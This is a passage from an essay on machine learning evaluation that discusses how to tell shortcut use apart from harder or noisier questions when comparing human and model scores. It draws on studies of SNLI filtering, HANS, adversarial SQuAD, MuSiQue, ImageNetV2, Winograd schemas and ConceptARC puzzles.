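| Chance level | 33.3 | 33.3 |
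| Score from always giving the most common answer | About 34 | Missing |
| Partial-input score | 72.0 | 48.5 |
| People: number, background, recruitment and conditions | Five old labels per question, one by its writer | Same labels |
| Average human score, with interval | 88.1, interval missing | 77.8, interval missing |
| Average model score, with number of runs | 92.6, runs missing | 62.6, runs missing |
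| Model score with random removal of the same size | 88.3 | Not applicable |
| Human-model gap | −4.5 (−0.2 with random removal) | 15.2 |
| Chance-adjusted ratio | 1.08 (1.00 with random removal) | 0.66 |
| Gap change, with interval | Not applicable | 19.7 (15.4 from random removal), interval missing |

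## Telling shortcut use apart from harder or noisier questions

After AFLite filtering, RoBERTa's score on SNLI fell about 20 points more than people's did, or about 15 after allowing for its smaller training set. The filter may have removed shortcuts that RoBERTa relied on, but a human-model gap can also widen for other reasons, and several may apply at once:

- The remaining questions are harder. People should then lose points too, and should regain most of them with more time or training.
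- More of the remaining questions are ambiguous or have a wrong answer in the key. Careful people will then stay divided however long they take, or will agree on an answer that the key counts as wrong.
- The makers selected questions that this particular model gets wrong. Other models of similar strength should then lose less.
- The format or the source of the questions changed. New questions of that kind should then lower the score even if they still contain the shortcut.

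If the model relied on a shortcut, it should score well on questions where the cue points to the right answer and badly, often below chance, where the cue points to a wrong one. Questions that are merely hard push a score towards chance but not below it.

Testing people on both versions of a benchmark, as Blüml and colleagues did with Atari games in 2025, helps detect questions that are harder for everyone. It can't detect whether questions were chosen because one model got them wrong, since those questions may be easy for people.

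### Filtering SNLI with weaker models

The 20-point figure comes from running AFLite on RoBERTa's embeddings. Le Bras and colleagues also filtered SNLI with embeddings from two weaker models, BERT and the older ESIM. The last row of this table is calculated from their scores.

| | Full SNLI | ESIM filter | BERT filter | RoBERTa filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (old labels) | 88.1 | 82.3 | 80.3 | 77.8 |
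| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 78.9 | 71.4 | 62.6 |
| BERT | 91.3 | 74.7 | 61.8 | 57.0 |
| ESIM+ELMo | 88.7 | 61.5 | 54.2 | 51.9 |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0 | 53.6 | 49.5 | 48.5 |
| Human lead over RoBERTa | −4.5 | 3.4 | 8.9 | 15.2 |

RoBERTa trails people by 3 points or by 15, depending on which model was used to filter the questions. So a gap between human and model scores measured after adversarial filtering means little unless the benchmark's makers name the filter model.

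The hypothesis-only score fell by 18.4 points with the ESIM filter and was only another 5.1 points lower with the RoBERTa filter. The score of a still simpler solver, based only on associations between single words and answers, fell from 54.5 to 41.1 with the ESIM filter and was no lower with the stronger filters. By contrast, RoBERTa's score on complete questions fell by 13.7 points with the ESIM filter and was another 16.3 points lower with the RoBERTa filter.

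More than half of RoBERTa's drop, 16 points, has no matching drop in the partial-input scores. Those points could still come from shortcuts, since neither simple solver can detect patterns that link the premise to the hypothesis. They could also come from hard or debatable questions, or from questions that RoBERTa in particular gets wrong. The simple solvers' scores may also have been unable to fall further, given how many "open" answers the RoBERTa filter left.

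The table also contains evidence of selection against the filter's own model. When the filter changes from ESIM to BERT, BERT's score drops by 12.9 points, RoBERTa's by 7.5 and ESIM+ELMo's by 7.3. When it changes from BERT to RoBERTa, RoBERTa's score drops by 8.8 points, BERT's by 4.8 and ESIM+ELMo's by 2.3. Each time, the model that supplied the new embeddings loses four or five points more than the next model. My best guess is that questions selected against RoBERTa account for about that much of its total fall. They can't be the main explanation, since the other two models' total losses on the RoBERTa-filtered set were even larger.

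### What a stronger filter keeps

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of the filter model on a larger scale in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They changed AFLite to filter only the evaluation questions and trained every model on the full training set. This avoids a problem with the SNLI figures, where the training questions changed too. They filtered SNLI, MultiNLI and two sets of multiple-choice commonsense questions with each of 18 models in turn, then tested all 18 on every filtered set.

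Models generally scored lower when a stronger model did the filtering. Most scored between 80 and 90% on the full MultiNLI set, but none scored above 45% (chance is 33%) after the strongest model had filtered it. No model rose in the ranking on the set it had filtered itself, and nearly all dropped several places, except the weakest, which had no room to drop.

SNLI and MultiNLI include five people's labels for each evaluation question, so Phang and colleagues could also check how much people agreed. People largely agreed on the questions that AFLite removed in its first round, whichever model did the filtering. Agreement on the questions it kept was lower when the filter model was stronger. If only three of five people chose the official answer, a model that gives another answer may have made a mistake or may have read the sentence reasonably. Phang and colleagues say they can't tell whether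 these questions are difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

Filtering with several models together might spread the unfairness more evenly, but it wouldn't fix the disputed labels, which appeared with every filter model. Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and not judging a set's difficulty by the score of the model that filtered it.

People can also select against a model when they write the questions. In the second and third rounds of ANLI, an inference dataset, crowd workers tried to write questions that RoBERTa would get wrong. When Phang and colleagues trained RoBERTa on other inference data, it scored well below chance on those questions, while most other models scored near chance. A below-chance score is therefore good evidence of a shortcut only if nobody wrote or chose the questions to fool that model.

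### HANS and mistakes that follow the cue

A test set built around one suspected shortcut avoids this problem. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models trained on MultiNLI assume a premise implies any hypothesis made up of its words. That rule gives the right answer when the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong answer when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge". They counted 2,158 cases in MultiNLI's training set that support the rule and only 261 that contradict it.

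The HANS test set has 30 sentence templates with 1,000 examples each. The shortcut gives the right answer for half of the templates and the wrong answer for the other half. BERT and three older networks, all trained on MultiNLI, got almost everything right where the shortcut works and mostly scored below 10% where it fails. Because there are two possible answers, a model that was guessing because the sentences were too hard would have scored about 50% on both halves.

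HANS is also harder for people than MultiNLI. Ninety-five crowd workers averaged 76% on HANS, while an earlier study found 92% for crowd workers on MultiNLI. The HANS workers scored 75% where the shortcut works and 77% where it fails, so their mistakes didn't follow the shortcut. Without this breakdown, a reader could attribute much of the models' trouble to difficulty.

This suggests a simple measure for any benchmark whose makers know the cue:

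cue effect = score where the cue points to the right answer − score where it points to a wrong one

The cue effect was above 90 points for most of the models' results on HANS and −2 points for the crowd workers. Harder questions lower accuracy both when the cue points to the right answer and when it points to the wrong one, so the cue effect stays roughly the same unless both accuracies fall close to chance. A solver that answers "true" to everything would also have a large cue effect on HANS, but it would not score well on MultiNLI, and these models did.

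McCoy and colleagues also tested three linguists unfamiliar with HANS, who averaged 97%. The answer key must therefore be mostly sound, and the crowd workers' low score must come from difficulty or carelessness more than from ambiguity. Some HANS sentences resemble ones known to mislead readers. In an earlier experiment, some people who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" said afterwards that Jerry had played the violin.

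Testing a few experts like this is probably the cheapest way to separate hard questions from bad ones. If the experts agree with the answer key, the questions are hard. If they stay divided, the questions are ambiguous. If they agree on a different answer, the key is probably wrong.

The models could also do better with extra training data. McCoy and colleagues retrained them on MultiNLI plus 30,000 new examples built like those in HANS, equal to about 8% of the original training set. Three of the four models then did very well, and the fourth failed mainly on examples that depend on word order, which it can't use. The models may have improved partly by memorising the templates. When the researchers left some templates out of the extra training, BERT handled several of them but scored 0% on passive sentences where the hypothesis does follow from the premise.

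HANS also provides some independent evidence about SNLI. Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on all of SNLI, on 182,000 questions that AFLite had kept, and on 182,000 random ones. They tested each version on the HANS questions where the rule fails. In these questions, the hypothesis reuses the premise's words in a different order, copies a run of consecutive words, or copies a complete clause or phrase.

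| Training questions | Words reordered | Consecutive words | Complete phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 550,000 | 88.4 | 28.2 | 21.7 |
| 182,000 random | 56.6 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| 182,000 kept by AFLite | 94.1 | 46.3 | 38.5 |

AFLite did not use HANS for filtering, so it probably removed questions that encouraged this shortcut. The size of the effect is uncertain because some of these scores had a standard deviation of about 15 points across training runs. Even after training on the filtered data, RoBERTa scored below 50% on two of the three kinds of HANS question.

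### A misleading sentence in the paragraph

Another way to test for a shortcut is to keep the question the same and add text that shouldn't affect the answer. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, did this with the reading test SQuAD by adding a sentence to the end of a paragraph that resembled the question but was about something else. For a question about which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, the correct answer is John Elway. The added sentence gives the jersey number of a quarterback called Jeff Dean in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". One of the models then changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

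A program made each sentence by changing names, numbers and other words in the question, inventing an answer and turning the result into a statement. Five crowd workers each corrected the grammar, and three others threw out versions that were still ungrammatical or that conflicted with the right answer. This left up to five versions of each sentence. Jia and Liang added a version at random in one condition, and in the other they tried every version and kept the solver's worst result.

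| | Original | Random version | Worst version |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |
| Sixteen models, average | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| Human lead | 17.2 | 42.6 | 43.1 |

(The scores are F1, and the models' average for the random version is calculated from their individual scores.)

Jia and Liang explain that most of people's 13-point fall on the worst version may have nothing to do with the added sentences. Each human answer is the majority vote of three workers, with a new vote for each version. If every vote has a 92.6% chance of being right and mistakes are independent, the chance that three votes are all right is 0.926³, or 79%. People could therefore score about 79% on the worst of three versions even if the added sentences never distracted them. The models give the same answer whenever they see the same paragraph, so random mistakes of this kind don't lower their scores.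 On the random version, which makes for a fairer comparison, people lost 3.4 points and the models lost 28.8.

The random version also rules out several rival explanations. The questions, answers and source stayed the same, and no model helped choose the added sentences. Jia and Liang checked 100 cases where one model had failed, and found a problem with the added sentence in only one. Human scores fell only slightly, which suggests that the paragraphs didn't become much harder.

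That leaves matching words with the question, which is a shortcut, and unfamiliarity, since the models had learned from paragraphs without a stray sentence at the end. Other experiments in the same paper suggest that both matter. Jia and Liang searched for sequences of ten common words that would confuse each of four models, without drawing on the words of the question. These gibberish sequences lowered the four models' average from 75.7 to 46.1, so matching the question can't be the models' only weakness. The fall isn't comparable with the one from random sentences, because the search used the models' own outputs.

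### MuSiQue and questions that need every step

Researchers sometimes replace a benchmark with a new one built to avoid its shortcuts. HotpotQA questions were meant to require facts from two paragraphs, but people and models could often answer them from just one. In *MuSiQue*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) built longer questions out of simple ones. For example, "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" combines a question about who the first president was with one about who came after him. They discarded combinations where a model could answer the later question without the answer to the earlier one. They also kept the simple questions, their answers and their paragraphs from appearing in both the training and test sets.

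Their human test is a good example of how to compare benchmarks. They drew 125 questions from each of HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, shuffled them together, and gave them to the same crowd workers with the same instructions and interface. Three workers answered each question, and they used the most common answer.

| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |
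| Model that reads one paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |

People scored 6.5 points lower on MuSiQue than on HotpotQA, while the one-paragraph model scored 32.8 points lower. The best complete model trailed people by 3.4 points on 2WikiMultihopQA and by 28.2 points on MuSiQue.

The fall in human scores is uncertain because, with 125 questions per dataset, its margin of error is nearly ±10 points. People may have found MuSiQue no harder or a good deal harder. Trivedi and colleagues also used only workers who had scored above 75 on all three datasets in a trial round. A worker who did well on HotpotQA but struggled with MuSiQue would not have qualified, which could make the fall look smaller than it is.

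MuSiQue differs from HotpotQA in more than its shortcuts. Its questions take up to four steps instead of two, and each comes with 20 paragraphs instead of ten. Trivedi and colleagues therefore built versions of MuSiQue that each lacked one feature, and trained and tested a one-paragraph model and a complete model on every version.

| Version | One-paragraph model | Complete model |
|---|---|---|
| Finished MuSiQue | 32.0 | 42.3 |
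| Without the filter for skippable steps | 59.2 | 60.6 |
| Ordinary random split into training and test | 85.1 | 87.3 |
| Ten paragraphs, irrelevant ones from all of Wikipedia | 42.5 | 57.2 |
| Ten paragraphs, irrelevant ones from other source questions | 28.0 | 54.1 |

Without the filter for skippable steps, the complete model scored only 1.4 points higher than the model that reads one paragraph. With the filter, it scored 10.3 points higher. (A language model wrote the questions for the unfiltered version, and people wrote the others, so the wording may also have had some effect.)

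The last two rows show a shortcut being removed with little added difficulty. Taking the irrelevant paragraphs from other source questions lowered the one-paragraph model's score by 14.5 points and the complete model's by only 3.1. Going from ten such paragraphs to 20, as in the finished benchmark, lowered the complete model's score by another 11.8 points but raised the one-paragraph model's by four. By this measure, the longer context made the task harder without making it less open to shortcuts. Some of the 28-point gap on MuSiQue therefore probably reflects ordinary difficulty, but the amount is unknown because Trivedi and colleagues didn't test people on the intermediate versions.

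The MuSiQue paper checked whether its filter had selected questions that were hard only for transformers, the type of network the filter used. Transformers include BERT and nearly all current language models. An older type of network scored 13.6 on MuSiQue, compared with 52.7 on 2WikiMultihopQA. If the questions had been hard only for transformers, the older network should have scored much higher on MuSiQue.

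### ImageNetV2, where nobody removed a shortcut

Scores can fall on a new test set even when its makers aren't trying to remove shortcuts. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made a new test set of 10,000 photos by following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could. The models scored 11 to 14 points lower on it than on the original.

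They split a model's fall into three parts:

fall = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling gap

The adaptivity gap comes from years of adjusting models to the original test photos, the distribution gap from systematic differences between the old and new photos, and the sampling gap from chance. With 10,000 photos, chance accounts for about one point at most. Each extra point on the original set came with about 1.1 points on the new one, whereas newer models should have gained less on the new photos if adaptivity were the main cause. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photos were slightly harder. When they built a test set from only the easiest candidates, the models got almost exactly their original scores.

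They had tried to prevent such a difference. They measured each photo's selection frequency, the share of crowd workers who pick the photo out of a grid as showing a named object. They then chose new photos whose frequencies matched those of the originals. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed why this didn't work. Only about ten workers had judged each photo, and the candidate photos were probably less clear on average than ImageNet's, so a candidate's high measured frequency was often due to chance.

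Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping a pile of fair coins ten times each and keeping the ones that always land heads. So far, those coins look the same as coins that can only land heads, but another ten flips will separate them. In a simple mathematical version of the problem, with *n* workers per photo,

share of new photos that match as intended = *n* / (*n* + α + β)

where α and β describe how selection frequencies vary among the candidates. The other photos are no clearer than the candidate pool as a whole. With ten workers and α = β = 2, an illustrative choice, that is 29% of the new set.

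When Engstrom and colleagues measured the frequencies again with 40 workers per photo, the originals averaged 85.2% and the new photos 80.7%. They then estimated that if the two sets had truly matched, models' scores would have fallen by an average of 3.6 points (±1.5) instead of 11.7. That estimate depends on a statistical model of the workers' answers. A cruder adjustment, which uses the measured frequencies directly and so still contains some of the bias, left a fall of 5.7 points. By either estimate, the selection of photos explains at least half of the original fall.

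Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, tested people on both sets. Five trained people first labelled 40,000 images with every label that fit, so that nobody would be marked wrong for naming a different object in the same photo. They then classified photos into the 1,000 classes. Their accuracy was the same on both sets, while every model's fell on the new one. On the 590 object classes, people led the best model by 4 points on the original photos and by 10 on the new ones.

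Shankar and colleagues' result is compatible with the finding that crowd workers recognised the new photos less often, because the two groups did different tasks and the five labellers had practised for theirs. The new photos may well be harder for models and casual workers but manageable for trained people, as HANS was for the linguists. The result therefore doesn't refute Engstrom and colleagues' explanation, but it does show that a set slightly harder for models need not be harder for every group of people.

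So the human-model gap grew by six points although nobody had removed any shortcuts. In debiased sets with newly written questions, a similar change could be mistaken for shortcut use. The random-removal control can't rule this out because it works only for deletions. A better control is a second set of new questions, written by the same people in the same way, with the shortcut left in.

The problem with matching also affects text benchmarks. If the makers use a few people's answers to choose debiased questions that are as easy as the originals, some of the chosen questions will have seemed easy only by luck, and a new group will score lower on them. The makers can detect this by matching the sets with one group's answers and checking the match with another's.

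### Whether model rankings survive

If absolute scores depend so much on how people choose the questions, the models' ranking might be more reliable. The ranking hardly changed from ImageNet to ImageNetV2. The top model dropped to third, and AlexNet, from 2012, stayed in 64th.

Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems centres his defence of benchmarks on rankings. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he argues that rankings are benchmarks' main contribution to science because, unlike accuracies, they carry over between datasets. He cites ImageNot, a dataset that resembles ImageNet only in size. When researchers trained the main ImageNet-era networks on it from scratch, they ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

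Hardt does not extend this claim to current language models. These models have trained on unknown amounts of material that resembles the test, so a weaker model may score higher because its developers prepared it better. When many tasks are combined into one ranking, adding weak models to the comparison can also change the order of the best ones.

*One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree* (2026) measures how much benchmark rankings disagree. Across 61 language models and 24 benchmarks, the average agreement between two benchmarks' rankings was 0.52 on Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Without ties, two benchmarks put a share (1 + τ) / 2 of model pairs in the same order, which is 76% on average here.

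Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports high agreement between benchmarks, but the two results may conflict less than they seem to. Epoch AI uses Spearman's rank correlation, which usually gives higher values than Kendall's τ. A τ of 0.52 typically corresponds to a Spearman correlation of about 0.7. Agreement also depends on which models are compared, because models that differ greatly in ability are easier to rank.

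Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, propose training every model on the same benchmark-specific examples before testing it. They found that this improved ranking agreement on all 24 benchmarks and made it nearly perfect among models from the same family. It is a sensible way to correct for unequal preparation. But if the training examples contain shortcuts, every model will have a chance to learn them, as BERT did on ARCT, so the scores may become harder to interpret even though the ranking may be fairer.

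Debiasing can change rankings because it reveals real differences between models or because the scores are noisy. In Jia and Liang's test, a model called Mnemonic Reader rose from seventh place to first when they added misleading sentences. That change is informative because the sentences were picked at random and didn't favour any model. In Phang and colleagues' experiments, much of the reordering was probably noise. After the strongest filters, all the models scored between about 35 and 45% on SNLI and MultiNLI. If 1,000 questions remain, each score has a margin of ±3 points, so many of the models are effectively tied.

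A stable ranking doesn't prove that a benchmark is free of shortcuts. If every model gains ten points from the same cue, removing it leaves the order unchanged. A stable ranking also doesn't show where people would rank among the models. On ImageNet's object classes, the best model was 4 points behind people on one test set and 10 points behind on the other, although the models' order barely changed. Comparing people with models requires absolute scores, which Hardt says don't carry over.

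### What each pattern of scores allows

The table covers cases where the same people, or similar groups, answered both versions under the same conditions. "Partial input" is the score of a solver that is given only part of each question.

| Model | People | Partial input | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls a lot | Barely fall | Falls a lot | The model probably relied on the shortcut that the partial-input test detects. If the questions are new, a change of source could also contribute. |
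| Falls a lot | Barely fall | Barely falls | The cause may be a shortcut that uses the whole question, a new format or source, or selection against this model. Other models and a control set can narrow it down. |
| Falls a lot | Fall about as much | Barely falls | The questions are probably harder or noisier. Experts can check which. |
| Falls a lot | Fall somewhat | Falls a lot | Shortcut use and harder or noisier questions probably both contribute, as on SNLI. The gap change alone can't separate them. |
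| Falls more than similar models | Any | Any | If this model did the filtering, some of its fall comes from selection. Otherwise it may have relied on the shortcut more than the others did. |
| High where the cue helps, below chance where it misleads | Similar in both cases | Any | The model follows the cue, even if the questions are also hard, provided that nobody selected them against it. |
| Barely falls | Barely fall | Falls a lot | The shortcut was available, but the model didn't need it for most questions. |
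| Barely falls | Fall a lot | Any | The new questions may be confusing or badly labelled. The model may have memorised answers or found another cue. |
| Falls a lot | Not tested | Any | The new set is harder for this model. Nothing follows about the human-model gap. |

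## When a model matches the human score

A model that matches people on a debiased set may have the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. It may also have found shortcuts the makers missed, trained on very similar questions, or memorised answers. The Winograd questions show how hard it is to choose between these explanations. Their designers built them to resist shortcuts, and models came close to the human score within ten years. Some of the designers then argued that the models still lacked the ability the questions were meant to test.

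### From chance to the human score

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist, proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2010 as a better test of understanding than the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. The sentences were written in pairs, and the plan was to use only one from each pair, picked at random, so that relying on clues common to both would be no better than guessing. The designers expected people to score close to 100%, and held that no one could claim human-level ability for a program until it did the same.

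Kocijan and colleagues report that the best of six programs scored 58% on 60 pronoun questions in the only competition, held in 2016. In 2018, systems based on BERT still did no better than always giving the most common answer. The best score on the original 273 questions then rose to 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November.

Sakaguchi and colleagues reported the 90.1% when they introduced WinoGrande. On that debiased set, the best model scored 79.1%, against 94.0% for people. A later system reached 91.2%. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) also lists 87.5% for GPT-4, a 2023 model given only a few worked examples, and 83.7% for Gemma 2 27B, an open-weight model from 2024. Current models are far stronger than any of these.

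At 91.2%, the later system scores slightly below the majority vote of three workers (94.0%) but probably above the average worker, so whether it closes the gap depends on which human score is used.

### Why the designers were not convinced

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* accepts that the models solved the task but denies that this demonstrates common sense. Two of the five people who wrote it, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, had helped create the challenge, and a third, Vid Kocijan, had built the system that scored 72.5%.

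The designers reasoned that people use knowledge about sizes and containers to work out what "it" means in the trophy sentence, so a program would need that knowledge too. Kocijan and colleagues now call this inference a mistake. A language model trained on a huge amount of text can learn enough patterns to pick the right noun, but it may still be unable to use the fact that large things don't fit into small ones when it plans how to pack a box.

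They also blame the choice of questions. Winograd pairs are hard to write, and Davis, who wrote most of them, managed about three an hour. Many promising sentences had no natural counterpart to complete the pair, so the collection covers whatever happened to fit the format. Only one pair involves reasoning about what other people believe, and practical crafts and farming hardly appear.

The designers had also decided not to make programs explain their answers, because they saw no clear way to grade explanations. That made the test easy to mark but left it with little protection against programs that got the right answers without understanding the sentences. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, had warned Davis in a February 2011 email that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence without making progress on understanding.

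I think part of this argument holds for any model, because success on one narrow task does not establish a broad ability. But the evidence that models lacked common sense was that systems from around 2022 often gave nonsensical answers to other questions. We can infer little from that about the models of late 2026 without testing them on those questions too.

If a program can solve a task without doing what people do, then an unfamiliar method doesn't prove that the program lacks the ability being tested.

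### Rewording WinoGrande

A model that understands a sentence should also understand a paraphrase of it. Gevers and colleagues tested this on WinoGrande's 1,267 validation questions, because the answers to the test questions are private. They had five language models rewrite each question so that the blank came at the end. For instance, "the trophy doesn't fit into the suitcase because the ___ is too large" could become "the trophy doesn't fit into the suitcase because of the size of the ___". The researchers chose the best version of each question, corrected 433 by hand, and left out about 100 questions of doubtful quality.

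All ten models in the main comparison scored 6 to 12 points lower on the new wording. The best, Llama 2 70B, fell from 78% to 70%. Guessing would score 50%.

Gevers and colleagues looked for signs of memorisation. They found 22 of the validation questions in the training text of an older Llama model, but its various sizes did not score significantly higher on those questions than on the rest. They also answered and reworded 100 of WinoGrande's private test questions, whose answers Llama 2 70B had almost certainly not seen. Rewording lowered the model's score from 79% to 70%. On 100 of the original Winograd questions, which have been online for years, rewording lowered it from 88% to 66%. Memorisation may explain some of the larger fall on the old questions, but probably not the fall on WinoGrande.

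The researchers also scored the models differently on the paraphrases, which makes the fall hard to interpret. For the original questions, they put each option into the blank and measured the probability the model gave to the words after it, which are the same for both options. In the paraphrases nothing follows the blank, so they compared the probabilities of the options themselves. This favours common words over rare ones, whatever the sentence means. Gevers and colleagues think the new method measures the ability more directly, and suggest that it could explain the fall.

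One of their own results shows how much the set-up can matter. Gemma 2 27B scored 66% on the original wording in this test, while its developers reported 83.7% and the smaller Gemma 2 9B scored 74%. The gap of nearly 18 points between the two scores for the 27B model is larger than any effect of rewording in the main comparison.

The comparison also lacks a human score on the paraphrases. Three annotators checked 100 paraphrases for grammar and for the position of the blank, and all three accepted 85 of them, but they weren't asked whether a new reader would still choose the right answer. If people also lose eight points on the paraphrases, Llama's drop isn't evidence that it relied on shortcuts. A better test would have both the model and people choose between two labelled options, on the original wording and on the paraphrase.

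### Performance and competence

Psychologists distinguish performance, or what someone scores, from competence, the underlying ability the score is meant to measure. In 2020, the psychologist Chaz Firestone urged researchers to apply this distinction when comparing people with machines. One solver can score lower than another because it lacks the ability, or because something incidental keeps it from showing that ability. For example, a model that receives 16 frames of a video may miss an object it would have recognised in the frames it didn't receive.

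Shortcuts produce the opposite error, a high score without the ability. Much debiasing work focuses on this error, and some philosophers think this focus has led researchers to hold machines to stricter standards than people. Cameron Buckner argues that critics often compare machines with an idealised picture of human thought, although people also use rough rules and make systematic mistakes. Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe two related biases: overlooking incidental obstacles that lower a model's score, and dismissing a model's way of solving a problem because it isn't the human way.

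These warnings suggest that researchers who examine how a model got its right answers should also examine how people got theirs, and should check the wrong answers for signs of ability. A study of grid puzzles comes closer to doing this than most.

### The rules behind right answers

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of coloured-grid puzzles. The solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. ARC became famous when an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on one set of its puzzles in late 2024. ConceptARC is a simpler collection in the same style, built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" or "above and below".

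In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested three models on ConceptARC's 480 tasks. The models had to give the output grid and state the rule in words. They received the grids either as images or as text in which a digit from 0 to 9 stood for each colour. The human answers came from an earlier online study in which people saw images and coloured in the output grid with an editing tool.

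This table shows the percentage of tasks solved on the first attempt, at the medium reasoning setting. "Python" means the model could write and run its own programs.

| | Text | Text, with Python | Images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 60.4 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 55.0 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| People | | | 73.0 | |

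On text, o3 beat people by about four points, but that lead may not hold for such puzzles in general. The 480 tasks are 160 puzzles with three test grids each, so the margin of error on o3's score is between ±3.8 and ±6.5 points.

Claude also lost points because some of its correct grids were in the wrong format, for example with brackets around the rows. Accepting these grids raises its text score without Python from 60.2% to 72.5%, almost equal to the human score. The format requirement is the kind of incidental obstacle that Millière and Rathkopf have in mind.

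#### Intended, unintended and wrong

Beger and colleagues sorted the stated rules into three classes. An intended rule uses the concept the puzzle was built around. An unintended rule fits all the examples but uses something else. A wrong rule doesn't fit the examples.

In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Claude stated that rule almost exactly. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by the digits that stand for their colours, and remove the first two. That rule happens to fit the examples, so the researchers classed it as unintended. Gemini's output grid was also wrong. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude looked for the least common colours and chose the one with the second-smallest digit, which gave the right answer.

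One researcher classified each rule and a second reviewed the classification. When four of the researchers independently classified the same 192 rules, pairs agreed on an average of 85% of them, so small differences between models mean little.

The next table covers the settings with Python. The third row is calculated from the first two, allowing for rules that nobody could classify.

| | o3 | Gemini | Claude | People |
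|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved (text for models, images for people) | 75.6 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 73.0 |
| Share of right answers with an unintended or wrong rule | 27 | 27 | 19 | 7 |
| Tasks solved with an intended rule | 55 | 44 | 44 | 54 to 68 |

On text, o3's 75.6% accuracy was about 20 points higher than the rate at which it grasped the concept, so accuracy overstated its ability.

The human range is wide because, for about 19% of their right answers, people gave no rule or one too unclear to classify. If all of those answers relied on the intended concept, people solved 68% of the tasks with it, well ahead of o3. If none did, the figure is 54%, about the same as o3's. The second case is unlikely, because intended rules outnumbered the others by about ten to one among the human rules that the researchers could classify. People's rules also mentioned objects and shapes more often than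 the models' rules, which more often mentioned cells, rows and numbers. Still, enough rules are missing or unclear to matter, and a new study could avoid the problem by asking people to clarify vague answers.

#### Right rules and wrong pictures

On images, by contrast, accuracy understated how often the models had found the concept. With Python, o3 stated an intended rule for 40.0% of the tasks but produced the right grid for only 29.2%. The figures were 23.5% and 5.8% for Gemini, and 14.4% and 6.9% for Claude. The models often misjudged the size of the grid or put an object slightly out of place, and a model that describes the right change but draws it one column off scores zero. The researchers found visual errors of this sort in 49% of o3's answers and 77% of Gemini's.

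Nobody can do the same calculation for people, because the earlier study collected rules only for tasks that people had solved. Someone who understood a puzzle but coloured one square wrong counts as having failed, so the human score probably also understates people's grasp of the concepts, by an unknown amount. Even so, o3's 40.0% on images is below the lowest human estimate of 54%, so its difficulty reading images may explain part of the gap, but not all of it.

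#### What the stated rules can prove

A model could find an answer one way and describe another. Beger and colleagues checked whether each rule a model stated matched the grid it produced, whether or not the grid was correct, and found a match in more than 90% of cases. This rules out careless descriptions, but the model could still have made up a rule afterwards to fit its grid.

The rules also varied between attempts. When the researchers ran each model three times on 48 tasks, the rule fell into the same class all three times in only about 55% of the cases they could compare, although the overall share of rules in each class stayed stable. The study can therefore support a claim about how often a model uses unintended rules, but not a claim that it lacks the concept in a particular puzzle.

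People also never saw the digits. Someone who had to solve these puzzles from tables of numbers might start sorting colours by their digits too. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this. They reply that they are challenging the common inference that high scores on the text version show humanlike reasoning, and that this inference fails whatever people would do with digits. I agree, but the gap between 27% and 7% is then partly due to the two formats, and shouldn't be quoted as purely a difference between people and models.

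### If an unintended rule works

One could object that a rule that gives right answers is a good rule, whether or not the puzzle's designer thought of it. Beger and colleagues partly agree. They don't call unintended rules incorrect, and they note that unfamiliar methods can be welcome, such as when a model finds new patterns in protein sequences.

The unintended rules in their paper differ a lot in how well they would carry over to new puzzles:

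- For a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini's rule depended on whether a cell touches an empty area that connects to the edge of the grid. That is close to a definition of being outside a closed shape. It should work for shapes of any size or colour, as long as they have no gaps.
- For a puzzle about stacked shapes, Claude took the bottom shape to be the one that fills the smallest part of its surrounding rectangle. This works on all of that puzzle's test grids, since the shapes on top hide parts of the one below. It would fail if the bottom shape were nearly all visible and a shape on top were thin and sprawling.
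- For a puzzle about above and below, o3 relied on one colour having a larger digit than another. Swapping the two colours would break this rule, although the puzzle would stay the same for a person.

I would count the first rule as a success, the third as a shortcut, and the second as something in between. The 27% therefore includes sound rules, fragile rules and some that were wrong. The share that would fail on slightly different puzzles could be much lower. Researchers could measure it by changing the digits or colours at random, rerunning the models and counting how many of the right answers stay right.

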